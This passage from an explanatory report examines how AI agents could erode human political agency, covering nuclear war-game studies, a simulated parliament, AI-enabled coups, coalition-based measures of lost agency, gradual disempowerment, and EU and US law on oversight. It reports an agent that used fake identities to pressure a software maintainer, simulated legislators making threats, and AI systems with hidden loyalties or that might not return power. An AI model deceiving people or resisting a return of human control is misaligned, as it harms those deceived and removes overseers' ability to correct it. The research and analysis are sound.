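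Full-scale nuclear war was rarer and less deliberate than readers might infer from the table. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both GPT-5.2 games ended immediately, so they couldn't show what the model would have done on learning of the accident.

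The rules also favoured escalation. A model that went further than its opponent usually gained territory, much as the country that automates alone gets 4 points in the trade dispute. The program deducted forces after nuclear strikes, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. Some of the instructions encouraged escalation too. One scenario included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and it would be strange to treat a model's obedience to it purely as evidence of an aggressive character. That scenario also had a deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story.

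Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons lab, got quite different results with a different game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and could write any move instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

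League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know the cause. Others blame the models' training texts, which contain a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about backing down. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the form of the moves. This experiment would be cheap, so it is odd that people have argued so much about AI and nuclear war without running it.

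If they are right about goals, whoever writes the agent's objective has much of the real authority. Either "resolve the dispute on our terms" or "avoid a war without giving up the province" could pass for a minister's policy, and she may never see which one a contractor typed in.

Comparisons with people would help show whether the models are unusually aggressive. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play six roles in a crisis over Greenland, and compares their actions with those of human leaders in a database of territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. History is a better standard than another model, but superpower rivals may be a poor match for allies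 in a dispute, and no database includes a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

A model may also repeat historical events even when the situation has changed. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. An agent that does this would be little use in a new crisis, but it could still do well in tests based on old ones.

Payne's study covered only 21 games and had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. He says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and a leader who gets an aggressive recommendation four minutes before a deadline may not have time to find a better one.

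### Rival agents in a parliament

A simulated parliament may be closer to ordinary politics than a conflict between rivals with nuclear weapons. Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, built a society of 17 AI agents that included four legislators from different parties, a prime minister and ten citizens. It went through ten legislative sessions, with a budget crisis in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. A program searched the agents' speeches and bills for language about entrenching their own power, such as proposals to ban the minority from a debate, and combined the results into a score.

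With weak rules and open debate, the average score was 1.85, and one legislator threatened to cut projects in her colleagues' districts unless they passed her bill. A charter that required agents to put public welfare first and include minorities reduced the score to 0.92. Adding an AI mediator reduced it to 0.45, and the parliament passed nine policies instead of two.

The threats are less alarming than they sound, because Srinivasan and Patapati had given the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas. They also ran each version only a few times. The improvement would be hard to copy in a real parliament. The charter worked by adding its principles to the legislators' own instructions, but real parties would each write their own agents' instructions and could not insert a paragraph about fairness into a rival's. They would have to agree on a charter and check that the others had kept to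 it, which raises the same detection problem as the trade dispute.

### Pressure that nobody asked for

In these simulations, researchers placed the agents in a contest and gave them ways to threaten or deceive. An agent may also pressure people without being asked. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, someone who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept.

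The political parallel is fairly close, since a maintainer has formal authority over a small public good much as a planning officer does over a building permit. Suppose a developer tells an agent to get a warehouse permit approved by June. The agent could write to the officer posing as five residents who all want the warehouse. She might approve the permit because she believes the neighbours are happy, and the developer might never find out why. The AI swarms described earlier need an operator who wants to deceive people, but this case suggests that an agent may sometimes deceive people when given only an ordinary instruction to get something done.

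One incident can't show how often agents do this, or whether it works on officials. It also doesn't show that the agent's goal was power, since it may have invented supporters only to finish its task. Software maintainers may be unusually exposed because they often deal with strangers they know only through text. A member of parliament who meets her colleagues every day would be harder to fool with invented colleagues. But many councils accept comments by email from anyone who gives a name and address, so their officers may be no better protected than the maintainer.

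### Who has the better agents?

So far, the two countries in the trade dispute have had equally good agents, but political rivals often won't. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish inequalities in whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Giving everyone a basic agent would remove only the first.

In a public consultation on expanding a port, a shipping company might have 200 agents that read every document, draft amendments and prepare a reply to each objection overnight, while the local fishing cooperative has one free agent and a volunteer who checks its work at weekends. The company's agents could dominate the consultation without lying, because the cooperative couldn't read everything they produced. But 200 agents wouldn't necessarily be 200 times as useful as one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which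 adding very similar agents brought sharply diminishing returns.

Restraint is also harder to agree on when one side has a better agent. Suppose country A's agent is much better than B's, so that A gets 3.5 points and B only 0.5 when both automate. Mutual restraint would give A only 3, so it has no reason to sign the treaty. If A automates, B does better to keep human approval, which gives it 1 point, than to automate as well. People in B keep control of their decisions, but those decisions affect the outcome less. If B's agent later catches up, A may become interested in a treaty.

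Agents could also help weaker groups, as they may help small election campaigns. Sharp and colleagues suggest that grassroots groups could use them to draft policy proposals. The fishing cooperative might never have answered a 900-page plan without its one agent. If the alternative is no help at all, as it may be for such a group, even a poor agent is a gain. But coming to depend on the agent is risky, because people with few alternatives suffer most when a service fails or its price goes up.

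Much depends on whether the companies that control access to models, databases and other tools sell the cooperative the same agent as the shipping company or reserve the best one for customers who pay more. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. This is partly a projection from present trends, since few people use capable agents yet.

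### Seizing power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider an extreme case of unequal access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI could let a small group seize power without needing many other people to cooperate. Today, a leader who wants to cancel an election needs the help of officials, police and soldiers, any of whom can refuse or tell a journalist.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 300 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 95%. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance falls to just under 10%. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others and fear may silence everyone. But the calculation shows how a state's safety can depend on people who are each very unlikely to resist.

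Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which a small group could get such help. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which would then work much like the biased adviser discussed earlier but with the power to act. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and have better strategy and cyber weapons than anyone who might stop them.

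An obvious objection is that governments and armies still consist largely of people. Current agents mostly work on computers, and none of the government projects described earlier has clearly let an agent decide even a work permit application. A usurper would also need workers to keep the data centres and power stations running, and they could go on strike. This is a strong argument against fearing such a coup next year. It is less reassuring in the long term, because the leader may need to replace only those who would refuse to cooperate, and agents could help him identify them.

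Others would answer that a president's opponents will have agents too. Courts, regional governments, newspapers and opposition parties could use them to spot an illegal order or organise resistance. This would help if their agents were roughly as good as the president's and he couldn't cut off their access. But a president with emergency powers over the country's data centres might be able to cut it off immediately.

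The most hopeful reply is that AI systems could refuse illegal orders. Civil servants have careers and families to protect, and many obey orders they believe to be wrong. A model trained to reject illegal orders would not face these pressures, and it could refuse in every ministry at once. That would be a better safeguard than most states have now. But anyone who managed to remove the refusal would remove it everywhere at once, whereas a plotter has to win over human officials one by one.

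The agent would also have to keep refusing when given a persuasive claim of emergency. Most usurpers would hide that they are ending democracy and say that the state will fall by midnight unless the agent acts. Payne's results are discouraging, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in scenarios with deadlines and high stakes. But a nuclear game is very different from an order to arrest judges, and a developer could test directly how an agent responds to such an order.

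Such a leader could use foreign rivals as an excuse, saying that the country must remove human approval because its enemies already have. This would sometimes be true, but secrecy about military systems would make it hard for outsiders to check. Before agreeing, a parliament could ask him how much harm waiting for a minister's signature had done in the last ten disputes.

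## How can a loss of human agency be measured, and could it become permanent?

A leader who wants to remove human approval can point to the delays it causes, which are easy to count. What people lose without it is much harder to measure. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring this loss by working out which groups of participants can settle a decision and how many people those groups contain. Their method works best for committees, where everybody has a known number of votes, and is less informative about advisers. Whether a loss would be permanent depends mostly on whether people could still do the work themselves and had the bargaining power to demand it back.

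### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. They build their measures from decisive coalitions, sets of participants who can settle a decision if they agree. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) formally defines a coalition as decisive if the whole group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive.

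A five-member committee that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, because there are ten ways to pick three members out of five. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
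| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, nine of the ten coalitions include an AI system. The two systems need only one human vote to win, while the three humans must all agree to outvote them. With three AI members, the systems can decide alone, and the two humans need at least one system's vote to win.

The first replacement does the most damage by this measure, since it removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Someone watching only the votes might not notice, because four humans can still easily outvote one AI system. Counting coalitions therefore gives an earlier warning than waiting until AI systems hold a majority.

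The analysis so far has counted each AI system as a separate member with its own opinion. If the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote the same way, they act as a single participant with two votes. That leaves only four minimal coalitions: the copies with any one of the three humans, or all three humans together. If each human is equally likely to vote either way, the copies are on the winning side 88% of the time. Each human is on the winning side 63% of the time, down from 69% in a committee of five independent members.

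If three copies of one AI model and two humans decided by majority, the copies would win every vote as long as they voted alike. They would be the only minimal decisive coalition. This is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where only one minimal coalition is left and it can settle every question. If the three AI systems sometimes disagreed, the two humans would have a chance to form a majority with one of them. So a government needs to know how often AI systems vote differently, as well as how many seats they hold. Even copies of one model might vote differently if they had different instructions or read different files.

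An end state of this kind can also arise without AI. Arrow's theorem, a central result of social choice theory, applies to a finite group ranking at least three options. It assumes that the group's ranking is complete and consistent whatever the members want, that it respects any preference they all share, and that it compares two options only by how the members rank those two. Under these conditions, a single member must be decisive on every choice.

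This is because when two coalitions are each decisive, their shared members must be decisive too. In a committee of five, members 1, 2 and 3 form a majority, and so do members 3, 4 and 5. If both majorities were decisive under Arrow's conditions, member 3 would decide everything. Majority rule avoids this by allowing inconsistent choices, which is why the three ministers in the earlier example could keep cycling among the bypass, the rail link and the repairs. A government that wants all its decisions to be consistent therefore has a reason, besides speed, to let one system make them.

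A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign, though, and the number of coalitions means little without knowing who is in them. If five people must all agree, the only decisive coalition is all five of them, and nobody has lost their say.

### What the three measures can detect

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people lose agency, and the committee example shows that each affects the measures differently.

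If two of the five humans leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and each has two members instead of three. All the members are still human, so tracking only the share of AI systems would miss this change. If AI systems take the two empty seats instead, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, and only the membership changes.

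An AI system's control of the agenda may not affect any of the measures. If the system chooses the shortlist that five humans vote on, they can still form ten coalitions of three, all human. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to know which options the system left out, add them to the analysis, and notice that no coalition can obtain them.

Real cases show that counting seats can be a misleading way to measure influence. The board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has seven people and an AI system, SKAI. If it decides by a simple majority of all eight, it has 56 minimal coalitions (groups of five), and SKAI belongs to 35 of them. That count could overstate SKAI's power, because the system may only produce recommendations that somebody records as votes. The AI adviser of the UAE's cabinet has no vote and so belongs to no coalition, but it could easily have more influence than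 SKAI because it recommends a course on every subject that the ministers discuss.

Coleman described this limitation in another RAND paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He noted that analysing the power given by the rules helps to predict behaviour but can't do so by itself. In the committee with two AI members, one human who always follows their lead gives them control of every vote. If the AI members only carry out a minister's instructions, she holds the real power.

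Moon and Boudreaux could fairly reply that they include agenda control for this reason, and that a rough measure is better than none. Besides using their count, an auditor could test the AI system's influence directly by randomly changing or withholding its advice and seeing how often the decision changes. The bail trial in Wisconsin did this with an algorithm's risk assessment, though a cabinet might be less willing to take part in such an experiment.

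### What an override count can and cannot show

Boudreaux also told RAND about simpler signs to track over time: how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. Any ministry could collect these figures, but they are easy to misread.

The number of times officials override an AI adviser doesn't measure how well they check its advice unless the adviser's error rate is also known. If the adviser is wrong in 5% of 1,000 files, officials who override it five times have caught at most five of its 50 mistakes, and fewer if some of those overrides changed good advice. If it is wrong in only 0.5% of the files, the same number of overrides could mean that they caught every mistake.

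A change in the number of overrides is also hard to interpret. Suppose officials catch half of the system's mistakes and never change good advice. If a new version reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%, they will override it five times per 1,000 files instead of 25. They would seem to have almost stopped checking, although they still catch the same share of mistakes.

To estimate the error rate, a ministry could have a second team decide 200 randomly chosen files without seeing the advice. If the team finds mistakes in ten, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 8%, which would mean 20 to 80 mistakes in the 1,000 files. Five overrides would then have caught at most a quarter of them. This rough estimate is much more useful than the override count alone. The method works less well when a case depends on judgement, because two careful officials may disagree without either being wrong.

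The ministry could also measure checking directly by inserting 20 recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch, as long as it stops the wrong decisions before they reach applicants. Officials who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, so the result could overstate how many errors they normally catch.

Officials who approve each file in 72 seconds can't be checking properly, whatever the error rate. But long review times don't prove careful checking, because a file can stay open for ten minutes without being read. Counting the tasks handed to AI can also mislead, because some decisions matter more than others. A ministry that lets an AI system decide thirty kinds of road-sign order has given up less than one that lets it decide only which prisoners to release.

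None of these figures measures how many people could decide without the system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend measuring this too, and Boudreaux says they are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

### Gradual disempowerment

People can also lose power outside the offices and committees where such audits would take place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people partly because states depend on them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out laws, and soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more than elections, the more visible form of control.

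Some historical evidence supports the argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded public education and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. AI could give many more states an income that depends on few of their citizens, and unlike oil, it could also replace the police.

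This would weaken citizens because a strike would threaten less of the government's revenue. If a government raises €100 billion a year, €60 billion of it from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce would put €30 billion a year at risk. If AI systems later did most of the work and taxes on wages brought in only €10 billion, the same strike would put €5 billion at risk. The government would then have more to fear from a large AI company threatening to move abroad than from a strike by half the workforce.

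Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human agency in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI systems, so workers have less income and less power to strike. The companies use some of their profits to lobby against limits on automation and to build public support for it. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and replace some of their friends and colleagues. If people spend less time with each other, they may find it harder to organise against these changes, and the government faces less opposition when it allows more automation.

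Taxing the profits from AI to pay everybody an income could prevent poverty, but citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on their work. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made culture to protect people would gain power over what they could say. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because each remedy makes people rely more on another institution that AI is also weakening.

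Humans could lose agency because each company, ministry and customer chooses the cheaper or better service, without anyone planning the loss or any AI system disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In the milder version of their scenario, crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve and people vote as usual, but they have less and less influence over what the state does. Surveys of public satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect the loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of the economy, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Laws were hard to understand long before AI, so researchers would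 have to compare any increase in complexity with the earlier trend.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that governments could become less responsive well before AI replaces most human work. They describe a public consultation with strict identity checks, in which every comment comes from a real person. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. Even if nobody cheats, officials can no longer tell who cares once everyone uses AI to write.

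### How strong is the argument?

The past gives only indirect evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' forecast. They report that labour's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. They think AI will be different because it could eventually compete with people at almost every mental task, which would leave displaced workers with no other kind of work to move into. If many jobs continue to need people, for practical reasons or because customers prefer human workers, workers will keep much of their bargaining power.

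The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing wages. But the Norwegian state still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and police, so its experience can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another and still level off. Suppose people lose one point of economic power, and each point lost in either economic or political power causes a loss of half a point in the other. The initial loss leads to a further economic loss of a quarter of a point, then a sixteenth, and so on, and the total economic loss levels off at about 1.33 points. If each lost point instead causes a loss of 1.2 points in the other area, each round of losses is 44% larger than the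 last, and the losses continue until people have no power left.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that such links exist. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. But whether the losses would stop depends on how strong the links are, and Kulveit and colleagues leave the search for tipping points to future research.

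AI may also give citizens more power. AI Frontiers suggests that if AI helped people decide how to vote, ballots could be more frequent and contain hundreds of questions, giving voters much more detailed control over policy. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that computing has always supported both democratic debate and coercion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that easier communication and coordination could allow new kinds of institution. Boudreaux says his own agency has in many ways grown because AI lets him build apps and simulations. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could speak for people.

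These gains make citizens better informed and organised, but they don't make the government depend on its citizens. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that AI could give rulers better surveillance, an economy that depends less on workers, and armed forces made up of autonomous weapons. A ruler with all three could ignore the result of a ballot, whether it had one question or 300.

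The disagreement is partly about why governments obey election results. If they obey because the law requires it and officials believe in the law, better-informed voters will have more influence. But if they obey because ignoring voters would lead to strikes and mutinies, AI could weaken democracy however well informed voters are. Both reasons probably matter in most democracies, and it is hard to know how much each contributes while both are present.

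Citizens may also choose to use their power less. *Human empowerment in an AI society* observes that membership of some organisations, such as unions, now often means paying a monthly fee instead of meeting other members and getting things done together. People have less reason to learn how an institution works when it does everything for them. They still have the right to take part, but they may no longer know how to do so or who they could do it with.

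### Could people take decisions back?

The strongest objection to fears of a permanent loss of agency is that governments can revoke the powers they delegate. A ministry can cancel a software contract, and a parliament can repeal the law that allowed it. No AI system in the governments described earlier is known to have the legal power to prevent this.

Revocation could fail in the committee with three AI members if the committee chooses its own members, because the two humans can't remove any of the systems unless at least one AI system votes with them. If a parliament appoints the members instead, it can replace all three systems with people. An AI majority that decides only on road contracts is therefore much less dangerous than one that also decides who sits on the committee. In Moon and Boudreaux's end state, the coalition is decisive for all choices, which matters because one of those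 choices is whether to give power back.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human agency could become irreversible. One is that AI systems in control would have to decide to return power, and they might not. The other two apply much sooner. People might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI systems from the many institutions that use them might be very costly and complex.

Competition can also make it harder to restore human control. In the earlier trade dispute, once both countries let their agents act alone, a country that returned to human approval on its own would be at a disadvantage, although both would gain if they returned together. This is true even though each country keeps the legal right to change its mind and may have plenty of skilled officials. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes competitors stuck in this way with strategies that none can abandon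 alone. It also suggests that AI could help them escape by checking whether everyone is keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how delegation could destroy the skills needed to reverse it. The model assumes that people need practice to learn, forget what they don't use, and need some existing ability to learn more. After calibrating it to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, Park, Kim and Han report that it has a critical threshold.

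A much simpler model shows how such assumptions can produce a threshold. Let S be an official's skill, from 0 to 1, and P the share of files she decides without AI. Suppose each year she gains 0.5 × P × S × (1 − S) through practice and loses 0.1 × S through forgetting. Her skill eventually settles where the gain equals the loss.

| Share of files she decides without AI | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
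| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% or less | 0% |

She loses a quarter of her skill when she delegates the first half of the files, and most of the rest when she delegates another quarter. Somewhere between deciding 25% and 20% of the files herself, she crosses the threshold below which she eventually forgets everything. If her skill has fallen to 2% and she goes back to deciding every file, she needs about nine years to reach 40%. The numbers are invented, and a good training course would speed up her recovery. But they show why a ministry could delegate a lot of work with little apparent harm, then do great harm by delegating slightly more.

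An institution can also lose knowledge that no single official has. A model by Acemoglu and two colleagues (2026) treats general knowledge as something people build together as each of them learns. According to a summary from MIT, AI agents can answer so well that people put less effort into learning, which erodes the knowledge they share. Moderately accurate AI can still be beneficial overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. Shared knowledge needs continued learning to sustain it, so there can be a tipping point beyond which it collapses. In the model, better ways of pooling what people know always make this collapse less likely.

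A ministry could pool its officials' knowledge by recording why they decided difficult cases as they did and which options they rejected. The records would help new staff but might be of little use to someone who had never judged a case. People can also relearn lost skills, and many skills aren't worth keeping. Few ministries need officials who can calculate ten thousand pensions by hand, though a ministry may well need some who can tell when a pension rule is unfair.

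A ministry can find out before a crisis whether it could take its decisions back from AI. For example, a permit office might have 20 officials who, with AI help, decide 8,000 files a day. If each of them can properly decide 48 files a day without AI, the office can handle only 960 and would need 167 officials to handle them all. If all 20 still know how to judge a file, and each skilled official can train two newcomers a year, the office will have 60 skilled officials after one year and 180 after two. If only five still know how, it will need four years to train enough. If none do, it will have to find its first teachers somewhere else, and other offices that bought the same system may have none to spare.

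## What does the law require of human oversight and delegation?

EU law will require that people can override or stop some of the AI systems governments use, but it doesn't require a permit office, for example, to keep enough skilled officials to work without those systems. Most of the law on delegation concerns only whether somebody with formal authority made the decision. Under a European ruling on credit scores, it also matters how heavily that person relied on the automated score.

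### Who must be able to intervene?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets public benefits or asylum and those that help judges apply the law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's article on human oversight as it stood in July 2026, developers must design each such system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

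Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an official has to catch. An official who reviews 400 files a day, at 72 seconds each, could have the training, a stop button and an on-screen warning about automation bias, and still approve every file. The article does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a court might conclude that nobody can do so at that pace. Courts have not yet had to decide, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

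The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. If each confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If they look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 20%. The police and the border and asylum authorities don't need the two confirmations where EU or national law considers them disproportionate.

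Many of the government AI advisers described earlier aren't on the high-risk list. It doesn't mention ministers' chatbots, cabinet recommendations or the ranking of bids for contracts. Permit systems also seem to fall outside it, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, uses software that scores applications for permits and licences as an example of how bias can arise in systems that aren't high-risk.

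According to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, even a listed system can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* explains how this works in courts. Software that only sorts claims by type can be exempt, but not if it also recommends whether the court should admit a claim. This holds even if court staff review the recommendation, because the advice is so close to the final decision. The Commission therefore doesn't assume that a human reviewer has the real authority.

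### AI systems meant to influence votes

The high-risk list also includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* justifies this by citing the risk of outside interference with the right to vote, and exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in September 2026 (European Partnership for Democracy, 2026), so their examples may change. The draft classifies any chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate as high-risk, so the texting agents in the American midterms would be high-risk in Europe. It also covers websites that ask voters about their views and recommend the closest party, even if the websites favour no party.

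The Commission does not consider software high-risk if it drafts messages for a party to review and send. A campaign might therefore have a volunteer press "send" on every reply an AI model writes, and claim that the system only drafts. A regulator could answer that voters are still reading the system's output.

The rule depends on a system's intended use, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT cited fake local news sites when NPR asked it about congressional races, but its developer sells it as a general assistant. Whoever ran those sites wanted to influence elections, but may have needed only a drafting tool.

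The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| What the AI Act covers | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, including benefits, courts and elections | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
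| Public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers have to comply by August 2030 anyway, but campaigns have no such deadline. A party could keep using a persuasive chatbot from early 2027 as long as its design stayed the same, but it might well lose the exemption if it adopted the newest models. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before any of the high-risk duties apply.

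### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation that doesn't qualify for an exception could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends.

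The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman was unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

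If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA hadn't made a decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection.

The CJEU ruled that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it didn't matter that people at the bank were involved. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of how a company actually used their data. A regulator or court must weigh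 any trade secrets against that right.

A court applying the SCHUFA test to a benefits office would ask whether officials nearly always follow a score, not who signed the letter. If they do, the company that supplies the score might have to explain it as well. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to a legal test of real authority.

The test may be difficult to apply. The CJEU gave no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so in another case somebody may first have to establish how officials behave. High agreement with the system, like a low override count, is ambiguous because it may only mean that the system is very good.

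Article 22 protects only human beings, so a road company that lost forty contracts because of a ranking system couldn't use it. A government can also authorise automated decisions by passing a law with adequate safeguards. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reported that the Commission wanted to move away from Article 22's general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change.

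### May a public power be handed to a machine?

When a law gives an official discretion, she has to exercise it herself. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in Accardi v. Shaughnessy (1954). Accardi was facing deportation and claimed that the attorney general had given the immigration appeals board a list of people he wanted deported, with Accardi's name on it. The Court held that the board had to use its own judgement and gave Accardi a chance to prove that it hadn't, which he failed to do. American courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, so it is usually hard to show that an official signed a decision without using her own judgement.

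An English case from 1970 is closer to the problem of the AI adviser. A company called Lavender wanted to dig up gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. By this reasoning, the transport minister in the earlier example could not lawfully make it her policy always to sign for the company ranked first. But she could sign forty such awards if she had been willing to choose differently, and a losing bidder would struggle to prove that she had been unwilling.

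A parliament can authorise computers to make official decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. German administrative law permits fully automated decisions only where a law allows them and they involve no discretion or judgement. A pension calculation meets that last condition more easily than a building permit, which may depend on whether a house suits its street.

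American courts have accepted heavy reliance on an adviser. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that pays for affordable phone and internet services. A private company makes the financial projections that determine how much telecoms firms contribute, and its projections take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. Critics said the Commission merely rubber-stamped the projections. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Commission could change them and had the final say. If the same reasoning applied to software, an agency might satisfy the Court's test just by keeping the right to overrule the software.

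A defendant in Wisconsin also failed in his challenge to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* notes that the state's supreme court acknowledged that the program was opaque but rejected his claim that its use violated due process. The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The CJEU examined how lenders used scores in practice, whereas the Wisconsin court relied mainly on judges to follow that limit.

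### The case that automated administration can be lawful

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make the best-known case for automation in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argue that US law already lets agencies use machine learning for many decisions, and perhaps make some of them without a human involved in each case.

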